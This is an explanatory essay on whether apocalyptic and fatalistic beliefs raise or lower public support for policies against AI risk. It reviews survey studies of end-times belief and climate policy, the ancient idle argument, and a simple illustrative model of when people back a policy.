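# How apocalyptic and fatalistic beliefs affect public support for reducing AI risk

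## Apocalyptic belief, pessimism and fatalism

Apocalyptic belief is the belief that the world, or human civilisation as we know it, will end through divine or human causes. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Many people hold one of these beliefs, and some hold both. Either may affect public support for policies to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

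Some researchers and campaigners describe advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. They ask governments for safety tests, limits on the most powerful systems, or a halt to building them. The people they address often already have views about how the world will end. Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) report in *End of World Beliefs Are Common, Diverse...* that about one in three Americans expects the world to end within their lifetime. It is unclear whether a warning about AI will lead such a person to demand regulation or to ignore the warning. Scholars have debated the same question about climate change and nuclear war for longer, so much of the relevant evidence comes from research on those risks.

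### The terms

The Greek word *apokalypsis* means revelation, and it opens the Book of Revelation. Later writers used "apocalypse" for the catastrophe itself, and the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CDAMM) cites an example from 1894. CDAMM's working definition covers religious and secular beliefs about the destruction of the world, a physical global catastrophe or a radical transformation of the social order. It also covers the belief that such a catastrophe is merely possible, which would include almost everyone who has thought about nuclear weapons. A narrower definition, limited to people who expect the end to come, is more useful for studying public opinion.

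Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the last things, including how and when history ends. It need not create urgency. CDAMM's *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism* discusses 4 Ezra, a Jewish text from the end of the first century CE that counselled patience. By one scholar's calculation, the text put the end about 1,315 years after Ezra's death. A millenarian group, by contrast, expects an imminent and total transformation of the world, usually after a catastrophe. The historian Norman Cohn's definition required the group to expect salvation on earth. Catherine Wessinger, who studies new religious movements, later widened the definition to include groups that expect it in heaven.

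Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely. A pessimist may or may not believe that action could change that outcome. For example, a surgeon who thinks a patient has a one in ten chance of surviving without treatment is a pessimist, and operates because that chance is so low.

Fatalism is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* distinguishes the everyday meaning, resignation in the face of something that seems inevitable, from the philosophers' meaning, that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, gives another, that human choice and action have no influence on future events. Craig finds this barely coherent on its face, which is right if it is meant as a view about everything. But it makes sense as a view about one particular outcome, and is sometimes correct, since nobody can stop the sun from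 ageing. Someone can be a fatalist about rising seas and still wear a seat belt because they think it could save them. A fatalist can also be optimistic, for example by being sure that AI will turn out well whatever governments do.

Perceived efficacy is the belief that a response would work (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). People can hold one of these beliefs without the other. For example, many people might think that a treaty on AI would work but despair of getting one.

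Finally, a conditional warning is a claim that harm will follow if people take a stated course, and that they can avoid the harm by not taking it. Wojcik's *Avertive Apocalypticism* (2011) makes a matching distinction between unconditional apocalyptic beliefs, in which nothing can prevent the catastrophe, and avertive ones, in which people can prevent or delay it if they act in the right way. Wojcik's secular examples include Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which argued that a large nuclear war would end civilisation and that disarmament could prevent such a war.

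### Four cases

These terms overlap in ordinary speech, and it helps to try them on particular people.

**A Christian awaiting the Second Coming** holds an apocalyptic belief that comes from an eschatology, and belongs to a millenarian group if their church expects Christ's return soon. Many such believers are not pessimists, because they look forward to what follows. Whether they are fatalists depends on their theology. Followers of premillennial dispensationalism, the most popular form of prophecy belief among evangelical Christians, hold that human beings cannot prevent the final cataclysm. Wojcik adds that they often regard attempts to prevent it, such as promoting peace in the Middle East, as heresy. Dale Aukerman, by contrast, argues in *The Christian Century* that Christians cannot know when the End will come, so they should bear in mind that people may still avert an impending judgment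 by turning to God. A Christian who agrees with Aukerman can be certain that the End will come and still work to prevent a war.

A person who thinks it is too late to stop climate change is a fatalist about climate change. They also hold an apocalyptic belief only if they expect the warming to end civilisation, and many people who say "too late" may mean something milder. It also matters what they think it is too late to do. Flannery (2024), in *Why We Must Stop Saying "Climate Apocalypse"*, cites a 2019 *New Yorker* article in which Jonathan Franzen told readers that to prepare for the climate apocalypse, they had to admit they could not prevent it. This view combines fatalism about prevention with some confidence in preparation, and a survey that asked only about cutting emissions would miss that confidence.

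A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone unless governments halt it is giving a conditional warning. If the campaigner also thinks a halt is unlikely, they are a pessimist and hold an apocalyptic belief. Even then, they are not a fatalist, because campaigning for a halt only makes sense if a halt would work.

A person who thinks nobody can halt AI is a fatalist about the technology's arrival, but they don't necessarily fear it and may even expect it to cure cancer. If they do expect AI to kill everyone, they could think this exactly as likely as a campaigner does and still have completely different politics. They may also support measures other than a halt, such as having engineers test the technology.

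### Why doom talk might lower support, and why it might raise it

The argument that doom talk lowers support for policy, which can be called the passivity argument, has three premises:

1. People who hear warnings of doom come to expect doom.
2. People who expect doom think that action is useless.
3. People who think that action is useless withhold support from policies.

The rival, the urgency argument, begins in the same place:

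1. People who hear warnings of doom come to expect doom.
2. People who expect doom see more to gain from preventing it.
3. People who see more to gain support policies to prevent it, including costly ones.

Both arguments fail if the audience does not believe the warning, and both assume that people favour policies they think are worthwhile. They differ in their second premise, which is about what a person concludes from expecting doom.

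Flannery argues that the phrase "climate apocalypse" leads to fear, paralysis and naïve hope. Journalists and activists use it to spur action, but it carries associations from a long Jewish and Christian tradition, including the hope that a saviour will arrive. The argument draws on theories of symbols and social memory, particularly the anthropologist Sherry Ortner's tests for a culture's "key symbols". It explains why listeners might become passive, but measuring how many do would take surveys and experiments.

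Religious belief in an apocalypse can encourage either passivity or action. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, notes that visions of the end of the world inspired slave revolts in the Americas, including Nat Turner's in 1831. Davidson also describes two criticisms of apocalyptic talk about climate change that are hard to reconcile. Critics fear that people who think the catastrophe is inevitable will become passive, but also that belief in a preventable catastrophe will be used to justify too much, from heavier surveillance to military intervention. Critics who make the second argument are assuming that apocalyptic talk can raise support for action.

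The political theorist Alison McQueen is one of the defenders of apocalyptic language whom Davidson discusses. In her reading, Thomas Hobbes and the twentieth-century theorist Hans Morgenthau used images of the end so that their audiences would imagine it and then prevent it. She thinks such images can correct a tendency to underestimate global risks. But people cannot learn from these images which remedy to choose, so a frightened audience may still back a bad policy.

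Public opinion research has not settled the question either. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that a survey by Billet and colleagues found more support for extreme measures against global risks among people who felt that the end was near. This correlation cannot show that the belief produced the support. Yet UBC's press statement on the same research, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, includes the claim that dread of climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

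### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew the step from "it will happen" to "there is no point in acting" as the idle argument. Cicero, in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), which H. Rackham translated in 1942, sets it out with the example of a sick person. In outline:

- if fate has settled that you recover, you recover with or without a doctor;
- if fate has settled that you do not recover, a doctor makes no difference either;
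- fate has settled it one way or the other;
- so calling a doctor is pointless.

The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. It applies equally to good outcomes, since it implies that a patient fated to recover has no more reason to call the doctor than one fated to die.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BCE, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from connected ones. His example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever Socrates does. It is a connected fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, because Laius must first sleep with a woman. Similarly, nobody can say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia "whether or not he has an opponent". The doctor's visit may be fated along with the recovery, in which case the patient recovers *because* the doctor came. Rackham translates the term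 for such linked events as "condestinate".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this reply to be right, with two reservations. The reply shows that the idle argument fails, but not that fatalism poses no problem for rational deliberation. Philosophers also still disagree about which step goes wrong in a version of the argument that leaves out "fated" and refers only to what will in fact happen. Carneades, a later ancient critic, thought the whole line of reasoning careless and attacked fate directly. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, but something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate.

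The same reply applies to someone who says that AI is going to destroy us and that regulation is therefore pointless. They may have based their forecast partly on a guess that governments will do very little. If so, the predicted disaster depends on that inaction, as the recovery depends on the doctor's visit, and the forecast is no evidence that regulation would fail.

A consistent fatalist can answer that the end of the world is a simple fact, like the day of Socrates's death. Wojcik describes some believers who see the end this way and others who don't. Dispensationalists read the signs of the times as markers on a fixed timetable, not as causes of the end. The followers of Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in New York who died in 1995, expected a comet, a world war and other disasters to kill three-quarters of humanity, but they believed that prayer and penance could hold off the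 catastrophe. Logic cannot settle which group is right, but it does show that "doom is coming" and "nothing will help" are separate beliefs that need separate grounds.

People may still confuse the two. The passivity argument is about psychology, so it could be true of many people even though the reasoning it describes is bad.

### A simple model of support

A small calculation shows how much depends on keeping the two beliefs apart. Suppose that a person supports a policy when

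(p0 − p1) × h × V > C

where:

- p0 is the chance of catastrophe, as the person sees it, without the policy;
- p1 is the chance they see with the policy;
- h is the share of the policy's benefit that falls before they expect the world to end anyway;
- V is the loss that the policy would avoid;
- C is the cost of the policy, including any benefits of AI that it would delay.

Let V be 100 and C be 5, in whatever units one likes.

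| Person | p0 | p1 | h | Benefit | Supports the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 80% | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Fatalist | 90% | 89% | 1 | 1 | No |
| Optimist | 4% | 1% | 1 | 3 | No |
| End-times believer | 90% | 80% | 0.3 | 3 | No |

The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. It represents whether a person thinks the policy is worth having, but leaves out the separate worry that one vote or signature changes nothing. It also omits motives such as duty, identity and group loyalty, any of which can lead someone to support a policy they think is hopeless or oppose one they think would work.

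The pessimist and the fatalist agree on how likely a catastrophe is but take opposite positions on the policy, so a poll about likelihood alone could not tell them apart. The optimist thinks the policy would remove three-quarters of the risk, while the pessimist thinks it would remove only a ninth. The optimist still opposes the policy because they think there is so little risk to remove.

The end-times believer agrees with the pessimist about the danger and the remedy, and differs only on h. If a policy's benefits arrive evenly over a hundred years and the believer expects the world to end in thirty, h is 0.3. If the benefits all arrive within a decade, h is 1 and the believer would support the policy. Whether real believers discount the future this way is an empirical question. V can also vary between people. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia after the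 apocalypse, and a role for themselves in it, can tolerate threats that distress others.

In the model, a warning backfires when it reduces a person's faith in a policy by a larger factor than it raises the risk they perceive. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 20% and thinks a policy would remove a fifth of it. The benefit is 4, just short of the cost. If a warning doubles the perceived risk to 40% and leaves their faith in the policy unchanged, the benefit rises to 8 and they now support it. If the warning also halves their faith, so that they think the policy would remove only a tenth of the risk, the benefit stays at 4. If their faith falls further, they value the policy less than they did before the warning.

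## Five dimensions of end-of-the-world belief

End-times believers differ in how soon they expect the world to end and what they think will end it. Some expect God to end it, and others expect a nuclear war. Some look forward to what comes afterwards. Billet and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure these differences, then tested whether people's answers predicted how they responded to global risks, including risks from technology.

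### The scale and the survey

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether people thought the end was near, as Petrova explains, and Billet's team suspected that this question lumped together people with little in common. They developed the End of World Beliefs Scale in six pilot studies, with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. The finished scale has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and gives each person a score on five dimensions:

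- perceived closeness: how soon the end will come;
- human causation: whether human actions will bring it about;
- divine causation: whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about;
- personal control: how much influence the person feels they have over it;
- emotional valence: whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Human and divine causation are separate dimensions, so someone who expects God to end history through a human war can score high on both.

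Personal control is the dimension closest to fatalism, but it covers only the influence people believe they have themselves. Someone who feels powerless over the end of the world may still think that governments could prevent it. StudyFinds reports that the five dimensions proved distinct from fatalism, general pessimism and anxiety about death, so a high score on any of them does not make someone a fatalist.

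For the main study, in mid-2025, the researchers surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They preregistered it, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Respondents first completed the scale. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to read about one of five categories of risk, which they took from the World Economic Forum. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives examples of each:

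- economic: a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains;
- environmental: natural disasters or a failure to limit climate change;
- geopolitical: nuclear war or the collapse of states;
- societal: a pandemic or the erosion of social cohesion;
- technological: AI or disinformation.

Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, quotes the paper's three examples of such action: spending 10% of US GDP on the risk (roughly $3 trillion a year), imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and the social order.

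### Results for each dimension

People who felt that the end was close rated the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* presents this as a challenge to earlier research, such as David Barker and David Bearce's study of climate policy, which held that believers care less about the future because they expect it to be short. In the model, that idea corresponds to a low h. The new result counts against the simple prediction that people who think the end is near will want less done. It does not prove that h is high, though, because these people may see so much more danger that it outweighs their shorter horizon.

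People who believed humans would cause the end of the world also perceived higher risk, and UBC reports more support for extreme action among those who also thought the end was near. People who believed in divine causation supported such action less. Billet told DW that people who see the end as fulfilling a prophecy are unwilling to make sacrifices to prevent global risks. They may reason, as a consistent fatalist would, that no human action can change the end. But the same result would appear if these respondents trusted God to protect them or distrusted governments with emergency powers.

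Billet told UC Irvine that people who felt they had some personal control were more willing to accept dramatic intervention by government and in the economy. This fits the idea that perceived efficacy matters as well as perceived danger. StudyFinds reports that these respondents were also more willing to tolerate risk.

On emotional valence, people who thought the end would ultimately be good had a high tolerance for the risks but also gave more support to extreme action against them. Petrova reports that the researchers find this puzzling, since someone who welcomes the apocalypse has no obvious reason to prevent it.

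The tolerance is easier to explain than the support. Billet suggests that hope of a utopia makes threats easier to bear, which would explain the tolerance. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026) cites a study of mostly young evangelical undergraduates who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal. Experiments on belief in an immortal soul may also be relevant. In an 80-person experiment described by PsyPost, researchers prompted some participants to think about symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through something that outlasts them. Among strong believers in the soul, those who got the prompt were less inclined to agree with an article predicting the end of the world. Perhaps people who expect to survive death personally do not normally need the world to continue, and the prompt reminded them of a reason to want it to, but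 a study of 80 people is weak evidence for this explanation.

One of the three extreme actions was overthrowing the government and the social order. A person who hopes for a new world after the old one collapses might support that for its own sake, regardless of its effect on pandemics or AI. The researchers found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for the result, but a wish for upheaval is different from both. Separate results for each action would help test this explanation, because a wish for upheaval should raise support for revolution much more than support for spending.

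Another possible explanation is that some respondents give high ratings to almost everything, so they would appear to welcome the end, tolerate the risk and back extreme action. This can't fully explain the results, because such people would also score high on divine causation, which was associated with less support.

### Religious groups and controls

Religious groups differed widely on most dimensions, but respondents across groups tended to agree that humans play a part in the fate of the species. StudyFinds reports that evangelicals scored highest of the Christian groups on closeness, divine causation and positive valence. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions. Nonreligious respondents scored lowest on closeness and divine causation, but about the same as everyone else on human causation. Apocalyptic belief generally declined with age, but it held steady among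 evangelicals and seemed to rise among Muslims.

These profiles do not show which groups would support a policy. Typical Muslim and evangelical respondents scored high both on closeness, which went with more support for extreme action, and on divine causation, which went with less. Belonging to a church that teaches an imminent end is therefore not enough to predict which tendency will be stronger in a given person.

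The links between belief and response remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and fundamentalism. StudyFinds reports that apocalyptic belief ranked near the top in a comparison that also included cultural worldviews, personal experience of the risk and community norms. It accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived severity and 16% of the variation in tolerance. That is substantial for a survey of attitudes, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Using these beliefs to predict each person's severity rating would typically reduce the error by only about 8% compared with guessing the average every time.

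StudyFinds puts the 15% next to a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism, which makes politics look unimportant, but the two figures measure different things. According to the paper's wording, which Felton quotes, political orientation explained less than 6% of the variation in *apocalyptic beliefs*. That figure does not measure how well politics predicted people's response to risk.

Controls also cannot establish whether the belief about the end of the world or the perception of risk came first. Someone who has read a lot about nuclear weapons may conclude that the end is near because they already think the risk is severe. "Human actions will end the world" and "nuclear war is a severe risk" are nearly the same opinion, so some correlation is unsurprising. The link with support for action is more informative, because a person can think a risk is severe and still reject a response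 such as martial law. The order of the questions may have strengthened both links. Respondents answered 25 items about the end of the world just before the questions about risks, and some may have tried to be consistent.

To test whether apocalyptic beliefs affect policy views, researchers would have to change people's beliefs and see whether their policy views changed too. Changing the beliefs may be difficult. *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism (Imminent & Prepping Beliefs)*, a master's thesis (Good, 2026), describes an experiment that varied how abstractly participants in the southeastern United States were thinking and whether they focused on achieving gains or avoiding losses. Neither had a statistically significant effect on belief in an imminent end or in the need to prepare for one. A null result from one thesis is weak evidence that such beliefs resist change, but it is a reason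 not to assume that a short prompt will change them.

### What the results show about AI

Billet mentions AI safety as an area where communicators need to understand apocalyptic belief, and told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks like climate change, pandemics or AI as more severe. There is little evidence that this holds for AI in particular.

The 1,409 respondents were divided among five risk categories, so only about 280 people rated the technological risks. That category included disinformation as well as AI, and a person can worry about fake news without expecting AI to physically harm anyone. The paper's abstract and both universities' announcements give results only for the five categories combined.

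Because assignment was random, the 280 should resemble the rest of the sample, so the pooled results are a fair average over the five kinds of risk. But the average can hide differences between those risks. Belief in human causation might matter more for AI, which people build, than for natural disasters. Belief in divine causation might matter less for AI than for a war in the Middle East, which many prophecy believers expect.

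A separate analysis of the 280 people who rated technology could detect only fairly large effects. For a simple correlation near zero, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.05 in the full sample and ±0.12 in a group of 280. A correlation of 0.1 between apocalyptic belief and support for action would therefore be distinguishable from zero only in the full sample. If the six religious groups were of equal size, only about 47 evangelicals would have rated technology, with a margin of about ±0.3.

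The survey's measure of support is a bigger problem. Governments that want to reduce AI risk are mostly considering policies such as safety tests before release, licences for the most powerful models and rules on reporting accidents. These cost far less than a tenth of GDP, and they need a working government to enforce them. A person who wants to overthrow the government is unlikely to trust its licensing agency, while many people who would never accept martial law might be happy with compulsory testing. In the model's terms, the survey set the cost C extremely high, so it identified people who would accept almost any sacrifice, and they may be very different from the people who support ordinary regulation.

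The study gives some reason to doubt that apocalyptic belief in itself makes people passive about AI, because in the pooled results, people who thought the end was closer tended to be less passive. It gives less reason to think that believers would support any AI policy currently proposed.

### How many people expect the end

In the main survey, 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. UBC calls this a national sample, but the researchers recruited it to compare six religious groups. Jews and Muslims together make up only a few per cent of American adults, so the comparison needs far more of them than a random sample of 1,409 people would contain. Unless the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, 28.9% is not a reliable estimate for the country as a whole.

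Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe...* (2022) is a better guide to the population. Pew surveyed 10,156 adults in April 2022, recruiting them by random sampling of home addresses and weighting the answers to match the country. Ipsos asked about the end of the world internationally in May 2012, in a poll that the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) discusses. The shares vary widely with the question:

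| What people agreed with | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| We are living in the end times | Pew Research Center, US, 2022 | 39% |
| The world will end in my lifetime | Billet and colleagues, US, 2025 | 28.9% |
| The end of the world is near | Ipsos, worldwide, 2012 | One in seven |
| Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime | Pew Research Center, US, 2022 | 10% |

"The end times" is the loosest wording, because it refers to a period and sets no date for the end. Some Christians believe the end times began in the first century. Among evangelicals, 63% told Pew we are living in the end times, but only 21% expected Jesus to return in their lifetime, and 50% were not sure whether he would.

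The question about Jesus is much narrower than the end-times question. It leaves out everyone who expects a secular catastrophe, and believers could say they were unsure of the timing, which 27% of all adults did. Even among Americans with no religious affiliation, 23% said yes to the end-times question, and presumably few of them had the Second Coming in mind.

"The end of the world" is also ambiguous. Billet told DW that some people take it to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the Earth. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) cites two studies that asked specifically about extinction. A slight majority of participants did not think humanity would go extinct, and most of those who did put it at least 500 years away, so fewer than a quarter expected extinction within five centuries. The 28.9% therefore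 doesn't measure how many Americans think something like AI will wipe out humanity in the next few decades.

Some measures with "apocalyptic" in their name cover something other than belief in the end of the world. A University of Michigan researcher, writing for the Center for Political Studies, describes an "apocalyptic mindset" scale of five items, such as how bright or dark America's future looks. The average score was about 0.6 out of 1, and 56% of the sample scored above it. The researcher took this as a sign that extreme pessimism is not a fringe view, but in any roughly symmetrical distribution about half the people score above the average, however mild their opinions. The scale measures pessimism about a country, which is much more common than apocalyptic belief and may have different effects.

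People may also say they expect the end without acting on it. In the 2012 poll, 8% named December of that year, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. The Uehiro Oxford Institute notes that few people seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they expected never to repay, and concludes that most were not really believers. Its evidence is an impression of how people behaved, and someone who gave the prophecy a small chance would have had good reason to keep paying the mortgage. Still, the same doubt applies to the policy answers in Billet's survey, since respondents faced no consequences for telling a researcher that they supported martial law.

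In Pew's data, apocalyptic belief only partly follows party lines. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that we are living in the end times. But 68% of Black Americans, who mostly vote Democratic, said so, compared with 34% of white Americans. The share was 76% among people in historically Black Protestant churches. The belief was also more common among people without college degrees and people with lower incomes.

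Believers also disagree about what will happen before Jesus returns. A fifth of all adults told Pew that he will return after the world gets worse, a view theologians call premillennialism. Only 3% expected him to return after an age of peace and prosperity, and a third said he will return but nobody can know what will happen beforehand. Pew asked these questions partly to find out whether people who believe in the end times view the environment differently.

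## Christian end-times belief and climate policy

In Pew's 2022 survey, 51% of Americans who said we are living in the end times called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who said we are not. *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) calls this relationship modest.

Scholars disagree about why Christians who believe in the end times are less likely to support climate policy. Some think that people who expect Christ to return see little point in protecting a planet with no long-term future. If so, the same belief might also reduce support for preventing an AI catastrophe. Others think the reason is mainly political. Americans who hold this belief are more often conservative, and conservatives may oppose climate policy for reasons unrelated to the end times.

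### Doctrines about the end and about nature

Premillennialism is the belief that the world will get worse until Christ returns to preside over the millennium, a thousand years of righteousness. Premillennialists may see environmental ruin as a sign that Christ's return is close, so trying to prevent it may seem futile.

Postmillennialists believe that Christ will return after a golden age. Many think believers should help bring about that age by improving the world, which gives them a religious reason to prevent disasters. They could also become complacent if they think God would not let humanity die out before the golden age.

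Postmillennialism was common until the early 1800s, according to St Peter’s Church's *Our view of the end times should affect our politics. But how?* The article also discusses two Christian nationalist writers, Andrew Torba and Andrew Isker, who want Christians to stop expecting the world to end very soon because, they argue, this expectation discourages political organising. They are recommending a theology for its political effects, so a link between people's theology and their politics does not necessarily mean that the theology shaped the politics.

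Stewardship is the belief that God gave humans a duty to care for the Earth. That duty does not depend on when the world will end. Dominion is the belief that God gave humans the right to use the Earth for their own benefit. People can hold both beliefs, and Pew Research Center found that 48% of respondents did. Belief in stewardship is a poor predictor of concern about climate change. Among evangelicals, 86% told Pew that God gave humans a duty to protect the Earth, but only 34% called climate change extremely or very serious. Among people with no religion, 34% believed in the duty and 70% called climate change extremely or very serious.

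Some people hold these beliefs only loosely. Djupe and Burge (2022), in *Divine attribution?*, analysed a 2012 telephone survey of 1,018 American adults. Interviewers read out a dominion statement and a stewardship statement in random order and asked which was closer to the respondent's view. Of the respondents who heard the dominion statement first, 21% chose it, compared with 55% of those who heard it second. Among evangelicals, the share rose only from 28.5% to 38.4%. Both statements included the words "for human benefit", which may have made them easy to confuse. Even so, a belief that depends on which statement is read first is unlikely to be the basis of someone's views on climate policy.

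### Barker and Bearce's study

Barker and Bearce (2013) made the main statistical case for the theological explanation in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future*, using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an academic survey of Americans. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* dates the data to 2007, but Barker and Bearce date one of their figures to 2006 in a passage quoted in Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*

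The survey measured end-times belief with a single question, which asked whether respondents believed in the Second Coming, "that is, that Jesus will return to Earth someday". Overall, 56% of respondents said yes, including about three-quarters of Republicans. Respondents also rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life in future generations.

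Barker and Bearce controlled for party, ideology, belief in the authority of the Bible, demographics and distrust of the media, which they used as a proxy for climate scepticism. With these controls, believers in the Second Coming were more than 12 percentage points less likely to agree strongly that the government should act, and more than 10 points more likely to disagree.

Nature World News (2013) reports a figure of almost 20% for an analysis that left out party, ideology and media distrust. This could mean either that the gap grew to almost 20 points or that it grew by almost a fifth, to 14 or 15 points.

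It isn't obvious whether to control for political ideology. Barker and Bearce argue that ideology stems partly from traditional Christianity. If they are right, controlling for ideology hides some of the effect of theology. But if people hold conservative views for other reasons, leaving ideology out makes theology look more important than it is.

Barker and Bearce argue that believers see less reason to make sacrifices for later generations because they think life on earth has a fixed end date. Most people have little reason to doubt that humanity will continue indefinitely, so they see a point in making those sacrifices. Barker and Bearce compare believers to actuaries who estimate a shorter life expectancy for the planet than everyone else does. They also mention the rapture, the belief that Christ will take Christians up to heaven before the worst happens. This is a separate reason to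 oppose climate policy, because it reduces what believers personally stand to lose rather than the time they think is left.

If short time horizons explain end-times believers' weaker support for climate policy, they should affect attitudes to other long-term policies too. Barker and Bearce therefore analysed attitudes to other policies and concluded that people with short horizons often resist short-term sacrifices for hypothetical long-term benefits. This kind of test is most useful when end-times theology and conservatism would lead people to different views. For example, many conservatives favour paying down the national debt, which requires short-term sacrifices for long-term benefits. If end-times believers supported it less than other conservatives do, that would be good evidence for the time-horizon theory. If they oppose only the long-term policies that conservatives already dislike,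 their politics could explain the opposition.

### Separating theology from conservatism

Joe Carter, writing for Religion & Liberty Online, objects that nearly every orthodox Christian would answer yes to the Second Coming question. The doctrine has been in the Nicene Creed since at least 381, and the question sets no date for Christ's return. Someone who thinks Christ may return in ten thousand years would also answer yes, but has no reason to care less about the next century.

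A rough calculation suggests that Barker and Bearce's explanation works only if many people take an end several decades away seriously enough for it to affect their politics. In the survey that Djupe and Burge analysed, 13% of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime, as the Book of Revelation predicts. They would make up less than a quarter of the 56% who believe in the Second Coming. If only they had a shortened time horizon, their belief would have to reduce their own strong agreement by an implausibly large 52 points or so to produce an average gap of 12 points among all believers. Djupe and Burge also cite a 2010 Pew survey in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. If all of those people had a shortened time horizon, the required reduction would be only about 16 points.

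The climate question also causes problems. In *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* (Religion Dispatches), the religion scholar Robin Globus Veldman points out that the question combines four claims: global warming is a problem, the government should deal with it, the government should act immediately, and the reason to act is to avoid devastation and mass death. A respondent could reject any of these without being indifferent to the future. Many of the conservative Christians Veldman interviewed distrusted the government in general because they thought it had taken prayer out of schools and forced the teaching of evolution on them. Controlling for distrust of the media would only partly account for this distrust.

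Djupe and Burge's analysis comes closest to replicating Barker and Bearce's. Their respondents said whether they agreed that the US government needs to do more about climate change, a simpler question than Barker and Bearce's. The end-times question was also better, because it specified the respondent's lifetime. On its own, end-times belief predicted opposition to government action, as Barker and Bearce would expect. But the effect disappeared when Djupe and Burge added other religious beliefs, such as the belief that God controls everything that happens. When they also added beliefs about the climate itself, being evangelical was the only religious characteristic that still had a significant effect, about a third as large as that of believing that humans cause climate change.

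This is evidence against a large independent effect of end-times belief, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Only about 130 people in the sample expected the end in their lifetime, so the estimate is imprecise. Djupe and Burge also found that, among people who thought the weather was becoming more extreme, end-times believers were very slightly less likely to want government action, perhaps because they saw this weather as a sign of the end.

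### Political party

Party predicts Americans' views on climate far better than theology does. In Pew's survey, 83% of Democrats called climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 25% of Republicans. Among evangelicals, 78% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans did. When Alper compared people who were alike in demographics and religion, Republicans were 54 points less likely than Democrats to consider the problem serious. Evangelicals were only 5 points less likely than people with no religion, and highly religious people 10 points less likely than the least religious.

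Alper's analysis did not include end-times belief, so it does not show how much of the gap between 51% and 62% would remain between people of the same party. Pew identified a premillennialist group, 14% of adults, who believed both that we are living in the end times and that the world will deteriorate until Jesus returns. They were the least concerned, with 40% calling climate change extremely or very serious. Pew's percentages imply a figure of about 57% for all other end-times believers, only 5 points below non-believers. This fits the theory that specific doctrines matter, but party may also explain it, because premillennialism is common among white evangelicals, who are mostly Republican.

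The theological explanation fits Black Protestants less well. They were more likely than evangelicals to say we are living in the end times, but also twice as likely to call climate change extremely or very serious (68% versus 34%). Belief in the end times therefore does not always make a community indifferent to the climate.

Politics may also account for broader religious differences. *An (Un)Holy Trinity* studied 1,153 people and found that those who believed in God were less distressed about climate change on most measures than those who did not. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for left–right political orientation.

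### Veldman's fieldwork

Veldman's main evidence comes from 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians. Veldman did find end-times apathy in one small-town Pentecostal church, where the pastor preached that the last days had arrived. One member, Julie, was fatalistic in the strict sense. She described the decline of the polar bears as one sign of a world "coming to an end like it's supposed to", and she thought money for climate research was wasted because it would not help.

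People who believed in Christ's return but did not think they were living in the last days rarely talked like this. A woman named Jessa said that "the Bible didn't tell us to be stupid" and that living for God included taking care of the world. Most participants rejected the idea that end-times belief justifies inaction and pointed out that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college. Veldman adds that they showed little dedication to the environment beyond recycling. In the book *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, Veldman calls the minority who think the end is near "hot" millennialists and the majority who think nobody can know the date "cool" millennialists.

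Veldman's own explanation is that many evangelicals feel like an embattled minority in a secular society. They associate climate science with the scientists who teach evolution, and climate policy with a government they believe is hostile to them, so rejecting both becomes a mark of belonging to the group. In all nine focus groups, participants thought scientists were predicting an apocalyptic end to the world. They rejected this because they believed only the Bible could foretell how the world would end, and some may have heard it as another attempt to take God "out of the equation". On this account, end-times belief can affect how people respond to climate warnings without making them care less about the future, because it can make the warnings sound like a rival prophecy.

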